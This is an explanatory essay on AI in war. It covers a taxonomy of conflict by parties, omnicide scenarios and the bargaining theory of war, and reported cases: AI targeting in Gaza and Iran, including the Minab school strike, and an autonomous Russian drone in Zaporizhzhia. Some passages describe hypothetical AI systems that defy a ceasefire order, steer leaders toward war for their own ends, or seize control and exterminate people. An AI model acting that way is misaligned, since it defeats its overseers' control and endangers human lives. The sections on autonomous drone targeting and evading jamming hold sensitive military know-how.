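# AI-driven conflict between humans, between humans and AI, and between AI systems: the types and which is most dangerous

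## Who fights whom, and what the AI does

AI-driven conflict is conflict in which artificial intelligence (AI) advises the people who fight, operates their weapons, replaces soldiers or commanders, or fights for goals of its own. Some kinds have already occurred, most visibly in the war in Ukraine, while others, such as a war between humanity and an AI system that nobody can switch off, exist only in simulations and formal arguments. Research on the subject is fragmented. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) observe in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that work on advanced AI and war is almost exclusively about great powers. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that most work on AI safety deals with one system at a time and leaves out what happens when several interact.

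The cases can be sorted by who the parties are and what the AI does. A party is an actor whose own goals the fighting serves, so a weapon or an adviser that serves someone else's goals is not a party. The configuration of a conflict is the pairing of its parties: human against human, human against AI, or AI against AI. The AI may advise, operate a weapon, replace people, or pursue goals of its own.

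The answers constrain each other. An AI that advises a general, aims a drone or stands in for a rifleman works towards a human's goals, so the conflict remains one between humans. Only an AI with its own goals produces the other two configurations, which is why the table has five rows and not twelve. (People at war with an AI might well use other AI systems as advisers. That would give them a tool and leave the parties as they were.)

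| Parties | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human–human | Advises | Palantir's language-model tool for military planning |
| Human–human | Operates a weapon | The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 |
| Human–human | Replaces people | The Ukrainian robots and drones that took a Russian position without infantry |
| Human–AI | Pursues its own goals | An imagined AI regime at war with the people who reject it |
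| AI–AI | Pursues its own goals | Simulated language-model agents that exhaust a shared lake |

These examples are not equally well supported. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the planning tool with a screenshot from a promotional video by Palantir, an American software company, which is evidence of a product but not of a decision in battle. The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia case comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage. The New York Times reported their findings first, followed by The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). They say that operators launched the drone and an experimental AI system handled the targeting.

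A Ukrainian commander told Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, that his unit had stormed the position and taken prisoners using only ground robots and drones. The reporters say this claimed world first is hard to corroborate. A pilot steered the machines from miles away, so machines can replace soldiers in an assault without choosing the targets. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* gives an earlier example, a December 2024 operation near Lyptsi in which people also controlled the ground robots manually.

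In the last two rows, the AI regime comes from a story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), and the lake comes from GovSim, an experiment in which language models share a resource that they can use up. Researchers wrote the goals of GovSim's agents, so the experiment only stands in for AI systems with goals of their own.

Far more conflicts are between humans than in either of the other two categories. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records begin in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues cite this figure as one sign that the strategic environment is worsening. They group civil wars, proxy wars, wars involving smaller states and fights with armed groups as "non-great-power conflict". They think such conflict might rival great-power war as a source of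 catastrophe once AI is more capable, mainly because small wars can draw in large powers and terrorists can learn skills from them. They give reasons to doubt that great-power war is much more dangerous, but they do not estimate its risk, so they do not show how large the difference is.

### Hard cases, and where delegation ends

*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and that Russian drones defeated them. Although machines did the fighting, this was still a conflict between humans, because the robots and drones served the war aims of two governments. We classify a conflict by whose goals it serves, regardless of who or what does the fighting.

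Hammond and colleagues use "principal" to mean the person, group or other body on whose behalf an AI agent acts. They conclude that making each agent faithful to its principal does not prevent conflict if the principals want incompatible things. For example, two drone fleets can obey their principals perfectly and still fight a very destructive war.

One story in Critch and Tsimerman explores how far delegation can go before this stops being true. States use drones to guard their borders, first under remote control and then under AI systems that direct fleets of tens of millions. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations write "red lines" into the software. One violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and no leader can stop the fighting without seeming weak. The drones keep fighting even as the populations on both sides die.

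Most of that story is still human conflict under the rule. Letting software choose the targets does not change the parties, since people chose the war and the enemy. Automating the red lines does not change them either, because the leaders drew those lines for their own purposes. No leader wants the outcome, but human wars have escalated past anyone's wishes before. The drones at the end are harder to classify. They have no goals of their own, but hardly anyone is left whose goals they could serve, so "human against human" describes how the war began more than what it has become. Critch and Tsimerman classify the story under states.

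An AI system becomes a party to a conflict when its own aims explain the fighting. Suppose both governments order a ceasefire. If the machines stop, the war was human. If they continue because the radio link is broken or because their designers left out a way to recall them, the war was still human, but its controls failed. If they register the order and work to defeat it for an objective that their principals never set, they have become parties. Such a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In practice, it is hard to tell a misaligned system from one whose controls failed, because a refusal and a malfunction can look alike from outside.

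An AI adviser that steered leaders towards war for its own ends would be a party to the conflict, even if it used no weapons itself and humans signed every order. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes influence over the decision to fight from influence over the conduct of operations. It finds no evidence so far that AI systems have driven humanity towards conflict, but plenty of evidence that they play a growing part in operations, including reported uses of lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human decision) in Libya and Ukraine. On that evidence, those wars count as conflicts between humans.

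War between humans may still lead to the other types of conflict. Kempkey and colleagues describe how a long conflict could wear down the institutions of fragile states, which then use AI in place of people for intelligence, coordination and decisions. If the AI is misaligned, it would then have the information, power and autonomy to act on its hidden aims. They rank this among their most speculative pathways, and it depends on such states obtaining very capable AI. They add that the effect could shrink or even reverse if AI assists human decision-makers and people keep effective oversight.

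### Sorting by intent

Conflicts can be sorted by intent as well as by party. Critch, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, do this for omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. For each imagined route to omnicide, they ask whether it involved an intent to kill and, if so, whether that intent lay with states, other institutions, individuals, or AI itself.

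With "unintentional" there are five categories, and every possible omnicide falls into at least one. Many would fall into several, so Critch and Tsimerman put each scenario into the first category it matches, in the order just given, beginning with the unintentional. They count an omnicide as intentional even if the intent was to kill only some people. They borrow this from the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer who also kills bystanders has murdered them too. A war that its planners meant to keep limited thus counts as intentional omnicide if it kills nearly everyone.

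A story illustrates each category. The one for states is the story of the drone fleets and their red lines. In the story for institutions, robotics companies grow strong enough to defend themselves and end up in armed conflict with their own governments. One company releases lethal pathogens and withholds the vaccine as a bargaining chip. In the story for individuals, small groups rehearse destroying humanity in simulated worlds until the plan works. In the story for the unintentional category, robots take over the labour force and then politics. Solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve.

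Any classification by parties misses that last story, which contains almost no war. Some people revolt and the machines kill them, but most of the deaths come from hunger, which nobody set out to cause. A ranking of conflicts by danger would also leave this future out, so the most dangerous conflict may not be the most dangerous thing AI could cause.

Sorting by intent also divides the large human–human category in a way that matters for prevention. Threats can deter a government because it has cities and a population to lose, but they do little to deter a few people who want everyone dead, including themselves.

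The order of the categories also matters. AI comes last, so a scenario is classified under AI only if no human intent to kill places it in an earlier category. If a state launched a war of annihilation using an AI that also intended to kill, the scenario would be classified under states. Counting scenarios by category would therefore understate AI's role.

Even Critch and Tsimerman's story for the AI category combines a war among humans with a war of AI against humans. A social media AI obtains a copy of a far more general system, and the two announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of people accept them as a government, the rest refuse, and a global war between the two camps kills a large part of humanity. Later, when the AI systems can run an economy without people, they exterminate the survivors. The taxonomy assigns the story to AI because no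 person in it meant to destroy humanity. That is reasonable, but it depends on treating the war and the extermination as separate acts. If the doctrine of transferred intent were applied to the whole sequence, the case could fall into an earlier category. None of the stories comes with a probability. They show people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone that several routes are conceivable.

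### Conflict in the broad sense, and war

Hammond and colleagues define "conflict" to include far more than violence. In mixed-motive settings, where the parties' goals are neither identical nor completely opposed, they call an outcome a conflict if it lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one party could have done better without leaving anyone else worse off. This includes war, lawsuits, overgrazed pastures and an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.

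GovSim is a clear case of conflict in this sense, although no agent attacked another. In tests of 15 language models on a shared fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution, even the most advanced sustained the resource in only 54 per cent of cases. Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and from collusion, where AI systems cooperate when people would rather they did not. They acknowledge that other writers use the word "conflict" more narrowly.

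War, meaning organised armed violence between parties, is a small part of conflict in the broad sense, but the part most directly tied to mass death. The broad definition still captures the strange fact that war leaves the parties with less in total than they could have had. The political scientist James Fearon based his explanation of war on this observation.

### Why fight at all? The bargaining model

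Wars kill people and cost money, and both sides know this beforehand. They could avoid these losses by agreeing at the start to whatever division of territory or influence the war would eventually produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) therefore asks of every explanation of war what stopped the two sides from reaching such an agreement.

In a simple example, A and B can divide a prize worth 1 in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each loses 0.1 from the war itself. On average, A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.5. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 0.3, so A must get less than 0.7. Every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than war. If A gets 0.6, for instance,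 each side is better off by the 0.1 it would have lost by fighting.

In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the costs, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this interval, called the bargaining range, is the sum of the two costs. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stays just as wide. Relative strength therefore determines who gets what but does not by itself explain why anyone fights. Lower costs do narrow the range. If A's chance of winning is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.02, only splits that give A between 0.58 and 0.62 are better than fighting for both sides, though some such splits always exist as long as the costs are above zero. The costs are measured relative to the stakes, so even a bloodless war can have high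 costs if it is fought over something trivial.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability of victory, and the parties know this even if their estimates of it differ. Second, the parties don't enjoy gambling for its own sake; if they dislike risk, the range is even wider. Third, the prize can be divided. The model also treats each party as a single rational actor. Fearon sets aside leaders who misjudge out of bias and leaders who start wars whose burdens fall on others, though he grants that the second group matters a great deal in practice.

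Fearon finds that the two main obstacles to a deal are private information and commitment problems. Private information is what a party knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide or misstate. The parties could fix simple ignorance by talking, but a weak party gains by claiming to be strong, so an opponent may doubt a strong party's claims and offer it too little. If each side expects to win, they may see no deal that both would accept. A commitment problem arises when a party cannot make a believable promise to keep a deal once circumstances change. States have no court above them to enforce such a promise, so a state that expects to be weaker later may attack now, in a preventive war, because it does not trust its rival to honour acceptable terms once the rival is stronger.

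Fearon lists a third obstacle, a prize that cannot be divided, but finds it less compelling because parties can usually add money, link the dispute to another one, or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two sides that cannot split a throne could still draw lots for it instead of fighting, if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

The arithmetic applies to any parties, not only states, that have preferences over a prize, some chance of winning it, and something to lose by fighting. One can therefore ask what would keep an AI system from making a deal, just as one can with a government.

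### Two thresholds of catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people, within about five years. A forecasting tournament on the worst risks to humanity used nearly the same threshold, and *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay about it, doubts that anything in recorded history would meet it. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the people then alive, but over a few decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for better forecasting methods, imagines a great-power war in the 2030s, fought with nuclear and biological weapons and amplified by automated ones, that kills at least 600 million people. A toll of 600 million would be about ten times that of the Second World War but still below the threshold.

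An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, which gives forecasters a definite threshold. There is no such threshold for lost potential, which need not involve many deaths. If an AI system took power without bloodshed and kept people comfortable but powerless forever, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but if the survivors rebuilt, it would not be existential. The most dangerous configuration can therefore depend on which of the two outcomes one is trying to avoid.

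## AI that helps people choose targets: Gaza and Iran

The wars in Gaza and Iran fall far below either threshold of catastrophe, but they are among the best-documented cases of people using AI to help decide whom to kill. In both wars the armed forces used decision-support systems, software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to approve or reject. Both are conflicts between humans, and the software mainly changed their pace by letting an army consider many more targets and its officers spend much less time on each.

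### From data to strike

Suppose an army is looking for a rocket launcher hidden in a farmyard. Drones photograph the yard, and an antenna picks up phone calls nearby. Software matches the photographs and the calls to the same point on a map, a step called fusion. A model trained on pictures of launchers then marks a shape under a tarpaulin as a probable match. (If the target is a person, the model may instead score how closely that person's data resemble those of known fighters.) In the next step, called nomination, the software adds the yard to a list of proposed targets, perhaps with a suggested weapon. An analyst checks the nomination, and a lawyer and a commander weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain before a crew fires.

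People review a nomination only after several layers of processing. Unless a reviewer goes back to the original photographs, a nomination based on a mistake can look just like a sound one.

### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has publicly described one of its systems, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). The military's signals intelligence branch developed it, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023). Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that other programs gather and classify the intelligence, and Gospel then recommends a target to an analyst. The target may be a launcher, a command post or an individual fighter. If the analyst accepts it, the target goes to the air force, the navy, or ground commanders, who receive it through an app on their phones.

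Mimran estimates that 20 officers working without the system might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Gospel and its companion programs can suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, at least 50 times as fast. Arab News reports a steeper rise, from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day, but neither set of figures is official.

The military said it struck 1,500 targets in its 2021 war in Gaza, about 200 of them from Gospel, and more than 22,000 between 7 October and mid-December 2023. Brumfiel calculates that the daily rate more than doubled. The strike rate therefore rose much less than estimated target production. The number of strikes also depends on the supply of aircraft and bombs, and the 2021 figure already includes some targets from Gospel. It is unclear how many of the 22,000 targets Gospel recommended.

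There is no public error rate for Gospel, but there is evidence of a weakness in how the military trained it. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, studied the system's use in 2021. It found that the training data included many examples of targets but none of the things analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had not kept them. A model trained this way learns what targets look like but learns little about how to distinguish them from harmless objects that resemble them. The institute's vice president told Brumfiel that he hoped the military had since fixed this.

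Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from anonymous sources. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published their account in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. His sources in Israeli intelligence said that Lavender marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential targets. *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) summarises reports that the military trained Lavender on photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections, and that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. According to these reports, people with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point, and the training data included some civil defence workers, who are not fighters.

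The sources said the military knew that Lavender was only about 90 per cent accurate. This presumably means that about a tenth of the 37,000 people it marked, or 3,700, were not militants. If it had wrongly marked a tenth of all civilians, the list would have had some 200,000 names, because Gaza has about two million people.

The sources also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, compared with more than 18 years at an hour per name. An army with a long list can still spend longer on each name if it assigns more officers or strikes fewer people, but reviewing the whole list carefully takes much more of its officers' time.

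The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack, and that the IDF did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

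*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds the IDF's and the sources' accounts at least partly compatible. Both describe software that brings intelligence together and a person who decides what to do with the result. Both could also be accurate about the quality of review, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the sources describe what they say officers did. They contradict each other on whether the software rated people as likely militants. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

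Commanders chose some of the practices that Abraham's sources described. The sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, tended to bomb these men at home, and routinely used unguided bombs because the men had little military value. The IDF denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said most of its munitions were precision-guided. If the sources are right, even a target list with no errors would have led to many civilian deaths.

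### Maven and the campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign as head of US Central Command (Centcom), publicly confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He said that the tools could reduce work that once took hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. He did not name any system.

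Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites other senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. The system began in 2017 as Project Maven, a program that searched drone footage for possible militant hideouts. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it replaces eight or nine separate systems. A commander can select a target on the screen, see which unit is best placed to hit it, and choose among suggested plans of attack and munitions.

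In late 2024 the developers added Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can read damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Cooper's public remarks do not confirm this. American forces did hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

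### The school in Minab

One of the places hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The most detailed count of the dead comes from the town's general prosecutor, who gave a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Other counts range from more than 150 to more than 170. The prosecutor works for a government at war with the United States, but a toll of this size has independent support. Airwars, a research group that documents the dead by name and age, also found that more than 100 schoolchildren had died (cited in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026).

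Officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation gave the fullest account of the cause. They spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. The building stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a military site.

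Evidence against that listing had existed for years. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation described by the Air Force Times.

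Staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. The investigators said some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

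People had other chances to catch the error. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog) explains that when a target record is out of date, intelligence officers should check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They apparently did not do this sufficiently. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site either. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. However, the Defense Secretary had dismantled most of the teams that did them, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The investigators were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

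In March, officials initially told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and Semafor reported the same from its own sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The later account is largely compatible with this. People let the database go out of date, and nothing in the public record suggests that an AI model mistook a school for a barracks. But relying too much on software is also a human error, and it would not have happened without the software.

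The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike or officially disclosed AI's part in it. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon's report was nearly complete by September, but The Straits Times, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, reported in October that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. A United Nations fact-finding mission has already reported that it found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

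### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for problems because the machine has not flagged any. If Abraham's sources are right, officers in Gaza showed the first kind when they approved names that Lavender had marked. The second kind fits the investigators' account of Minab, where staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Maven's maker says that checking the intelligence was not one of the system's functions.

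A heavy workload probably makes this bias worse. Mimran told Brumfiel that analysts under pressure are more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, argued that reviewers have less room for judgement as targets arrive faster. Both were giving expert opinions about Gaza, and neither measured how often reviewers there missed an error.

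A hypothetical example shows how much the reviewer matters. Suppose software nominates 100 targets a day, 10 per cent of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Of the ten wrong targets each day, five pass. In general, the number of wrong targets that pass is the number of nominations, times the share that are wrong, times the share of errors that the reviewer misses. The table varies these numbers.

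| Nominations a day | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets that pass each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| 100 | 5% | 0% | 5 |
| 200 | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| 200 | 10% | 25% | 15 |

In the second row, the developers have halved the software's error rate, but the reviewer now trusts the software completely, which cancels the improvement. In the last row, twice as many nominations arrive and the hurried reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors, so three times as many wrong targets pass as in the first row. How well a human in the loop protects against wrong targets therefore depends on the share of errors that person catches. Cooper tells the public who is responsible when he says that people make every final decision, but he doesn't say how many errors those people catch.

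The example also shows why a moderate error rate matters more when targets are produced quickly. A team of analysts that produced 50 targets a year and got half of them wrong would send 25 wrong targets to be hit in a year. The software and reviewer in the first row would send 25 in five days.

### Does faster targeting spare civilians?

The IDF has said that Gospel helps it cause great damage to the enemy and "minimal harm to those not involved". Such software could help reduce harm to civilians. A commander who sees all the intelligence in one place may notice a clinic they would have missed on separate screens, and someone might have noticed the 2019 note about Minab if the database had been better connected. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the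 feature had already caught some anomalies.

Speed can also protect people on the attacker's side. American commanders wanted to disable Iran's forces before they could respond. Ten days into the war, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. It is impossible to tell from those figures how much of the fall was due to AI rather than the size of the bombardment.

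The claim that AI spares civilians is mainly about the harm done by each strike, while critics worry about total harm, which is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. In Gaza, the daily rate of strikes more than doubled compared with 2021, so total harm per day would have risen unless the average harm per strike fell by more than half, and there is little sign that it did. Brumfiel cites the Gaza health ministry's count of more than 18,000 Palestinians dead by mid-December 2023, most of them women and children, and an independent estimate that the war had damaged or destroyed a third of all buildings.

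This does not prove that the software caused those deaths. Israel was fighting a much larger war than in 2021, after an attack that killed about 1,200 people, and it would have bombed Gaza heavily even without Gospel. Hamas also operated among civilians and in tunnels beneath them. Meyer argues that the result depends on how an army uses the technology, and that an army willing to accept many civilian deaths will cause them.

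Still, the evidence that AI lets armies strike more is better than the evidence that it lets them strike more carefully. Both militaries have published strike counts that show the pace, and their officials have praised the software's speed. The claim that AI makes strikes more careful comes largely from the IDF itself, and outsiders have no figures for how often AI-assisted strikes in either war hit the wrong target.

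The outcome probably depends on how an army uses the time AI saves. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped staff draw up target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Centcom could have used those hours to look at recent photographs of each site. But it had orders to hit Iran with overwhelming force from the first day, and the officials who investigated Minab said this left less time to finalise the targets.

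## A drone that chose its own target: Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, and killed three people. Russian operators had sent it to the station, but Ukrainian investigators say its onboard software chose what to hit there. If they are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon. In Gaza and Iran, by contrast, software proposed targets and people approved them.

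### The strike

In the first account, which appeared in TSN's *РФ вгатила по заправці у Запоріжжі*, the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said that a drone had hit the petrol station's grounds, killing two people and wounding nine, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Nobody linked the deaths to AI until 24 August, when the New York Times published an investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises most fully. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack aircraft that Russia builds from plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. Molniyas carry up to five kilograms of explosive over 30 to 60 kilometres, depending on the version, according to Channel 24's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. This one flew in a group of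 about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The investigators say that these drones had no antennas for a control link. They had a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars.

Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot track second-hand units. Ukrainian investigators have linked the module to four families of Russian weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

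The data on the module was not encrypted, so the investigators could read it. They found pictures of the terrain, and code that showed which kinds of object the developers had trained the software to recognise and attack. From this they worked out that people had chosen the filling station, programmed the route and launched the drone, and that the software was supposed to look for an object it recognised on the approach, such as a propane tank, and steer into it. Before reaching that stage, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering below.

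The three people therefore died because the drone flew badly, not because its software mistook them for propane tanks. A piloted drone might have hit the same wall, but a pilot watching the video could have seen people at the station and turned away. This drone had no radio link, so nobody could do that.

People had also chosen filling stations as a category of target. TSN cites Le Monde's count of more than 150 stations attacked in the two months before the strike. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian strike on Ukrnafta petrol station in Dnipropetrovsk region* (2026) reports that one company, Naftogaz, had 37 stations destroyed in the first seven months of the year.

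### How it differs from a piloted drone

A standard Molniya sends video to its operator and receives steering commands by radio. Defenders can detect the signal and warn people, and they can also jam it with noise on the same frequency. Removing the radio prevents both, but the onboard computer then has to do what the pilot did.

The drone can find its way by visual navigation. Its computer compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground along the route and corrects the course when the two do not match. This makes the drone less dependent on satellite positioning, which jammers can also block.

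Near the target, the drone's computer recognises objects using a neural network, which developers have trained on many labelled pictures until it can mark similar shapes in new pictures. The network marks possible matches in flight, and the program selects one. The software then tracks that object from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it until impact.

The only new element is that the drone chose its own target. Russia put machine vision on its Lancet-3 drones in 2023 and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. An operator usually picks the target for such drones on a screen, and the software keeps tracking it if jamming cuts the link in the final seconds. Meduza reports that this kind of tracking was previously the only use of machine vision to have reached a large scale.

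An army may want a drone without a radio because radio signals can be jammed, but a person can still choose such a drone's target. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare, says that Russia is also testing a Molniya that trails a glass fibre back to its operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). The fibre carries video and commands, so the operator can aim the drone without a radio signal. However, a fibre can snag or break, and every such drone still needs a pilot.

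The autonomous version has no signal to jam, so Ukraine has to stop it physically. Within days of the strike, crews in Zaporizhzhia shot one down with interceptor drones, the first confirmed shootdown. The city has also put up about 240 miles of netting and placed plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition.

### What it is the first case of

Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the New York Times that nobody had previously documented a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Most outlets repeat this claim, which covers only documented killings of civilians by Russian drones. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) leaves out the limit to civilians and describes the deaths as the first that Russia has inflicted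 without a human in the loop. Neither version makes these the first people ever killed by an autonomous weapon, and older reports from Libya and from Ukraine's own side would count against that.

Almost all the evidence comes from Ukrainian air-defence officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, and Ukraine benefits if the world believes that Russia has crossed a line. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Bondar told the journalist Scott Nover in an earlier interview that she once worked in Ukraine's defence ministry. In the same interview, though, she was sceptical of hype about AI and described Ukrainian soldiers who laughed at the idea that killer robots were close.

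Some of the evidence has outside support. Reporters from the New York Times saw the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones and photographed the computer in each, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Tom's Hardware says investigators recovered a computer from that attack, while The Insider mentions only computers from other Russian drones.

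A missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its own target. A drone can fly to fixed coordinates without radio contact and explode there, as cruise missiles have done for decades, and its onboard computer may only navigate. The best evidence that software was choosing the target is the list of object types in the code, but the public has to rely on the account of the Ukrainian experts who read it.

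Beskrestnov's statements at the time left it unclear how autonomous the drone already was. On 1 July he reported a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, but wrote that navigation, target search and attack "will be" fully autonomous (quoted in UNIAN's *Плохой знак*). Two days later he called it the autonomous version and said that Russia was using it en masse in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). He may have examined more wreckage in between. "En masse" is also vague, since Euromaidan Press puts launches of all Molniyas towards Zaporizhzhia at no more than ten a day.

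It seems very likely that the drone flew without a pilot, and fairly likely that software was meant to choose the aim point. Ukraine could settle much of the remaining doubt by letting outside experts examine the code.

### Ukraine's own autonomous attacks

Ukraine may have killed people this way two years earlier. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a 2024 test near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters flew to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", searching for and attacking targets with no link to any operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Operators who later flew piloted drones over the area concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

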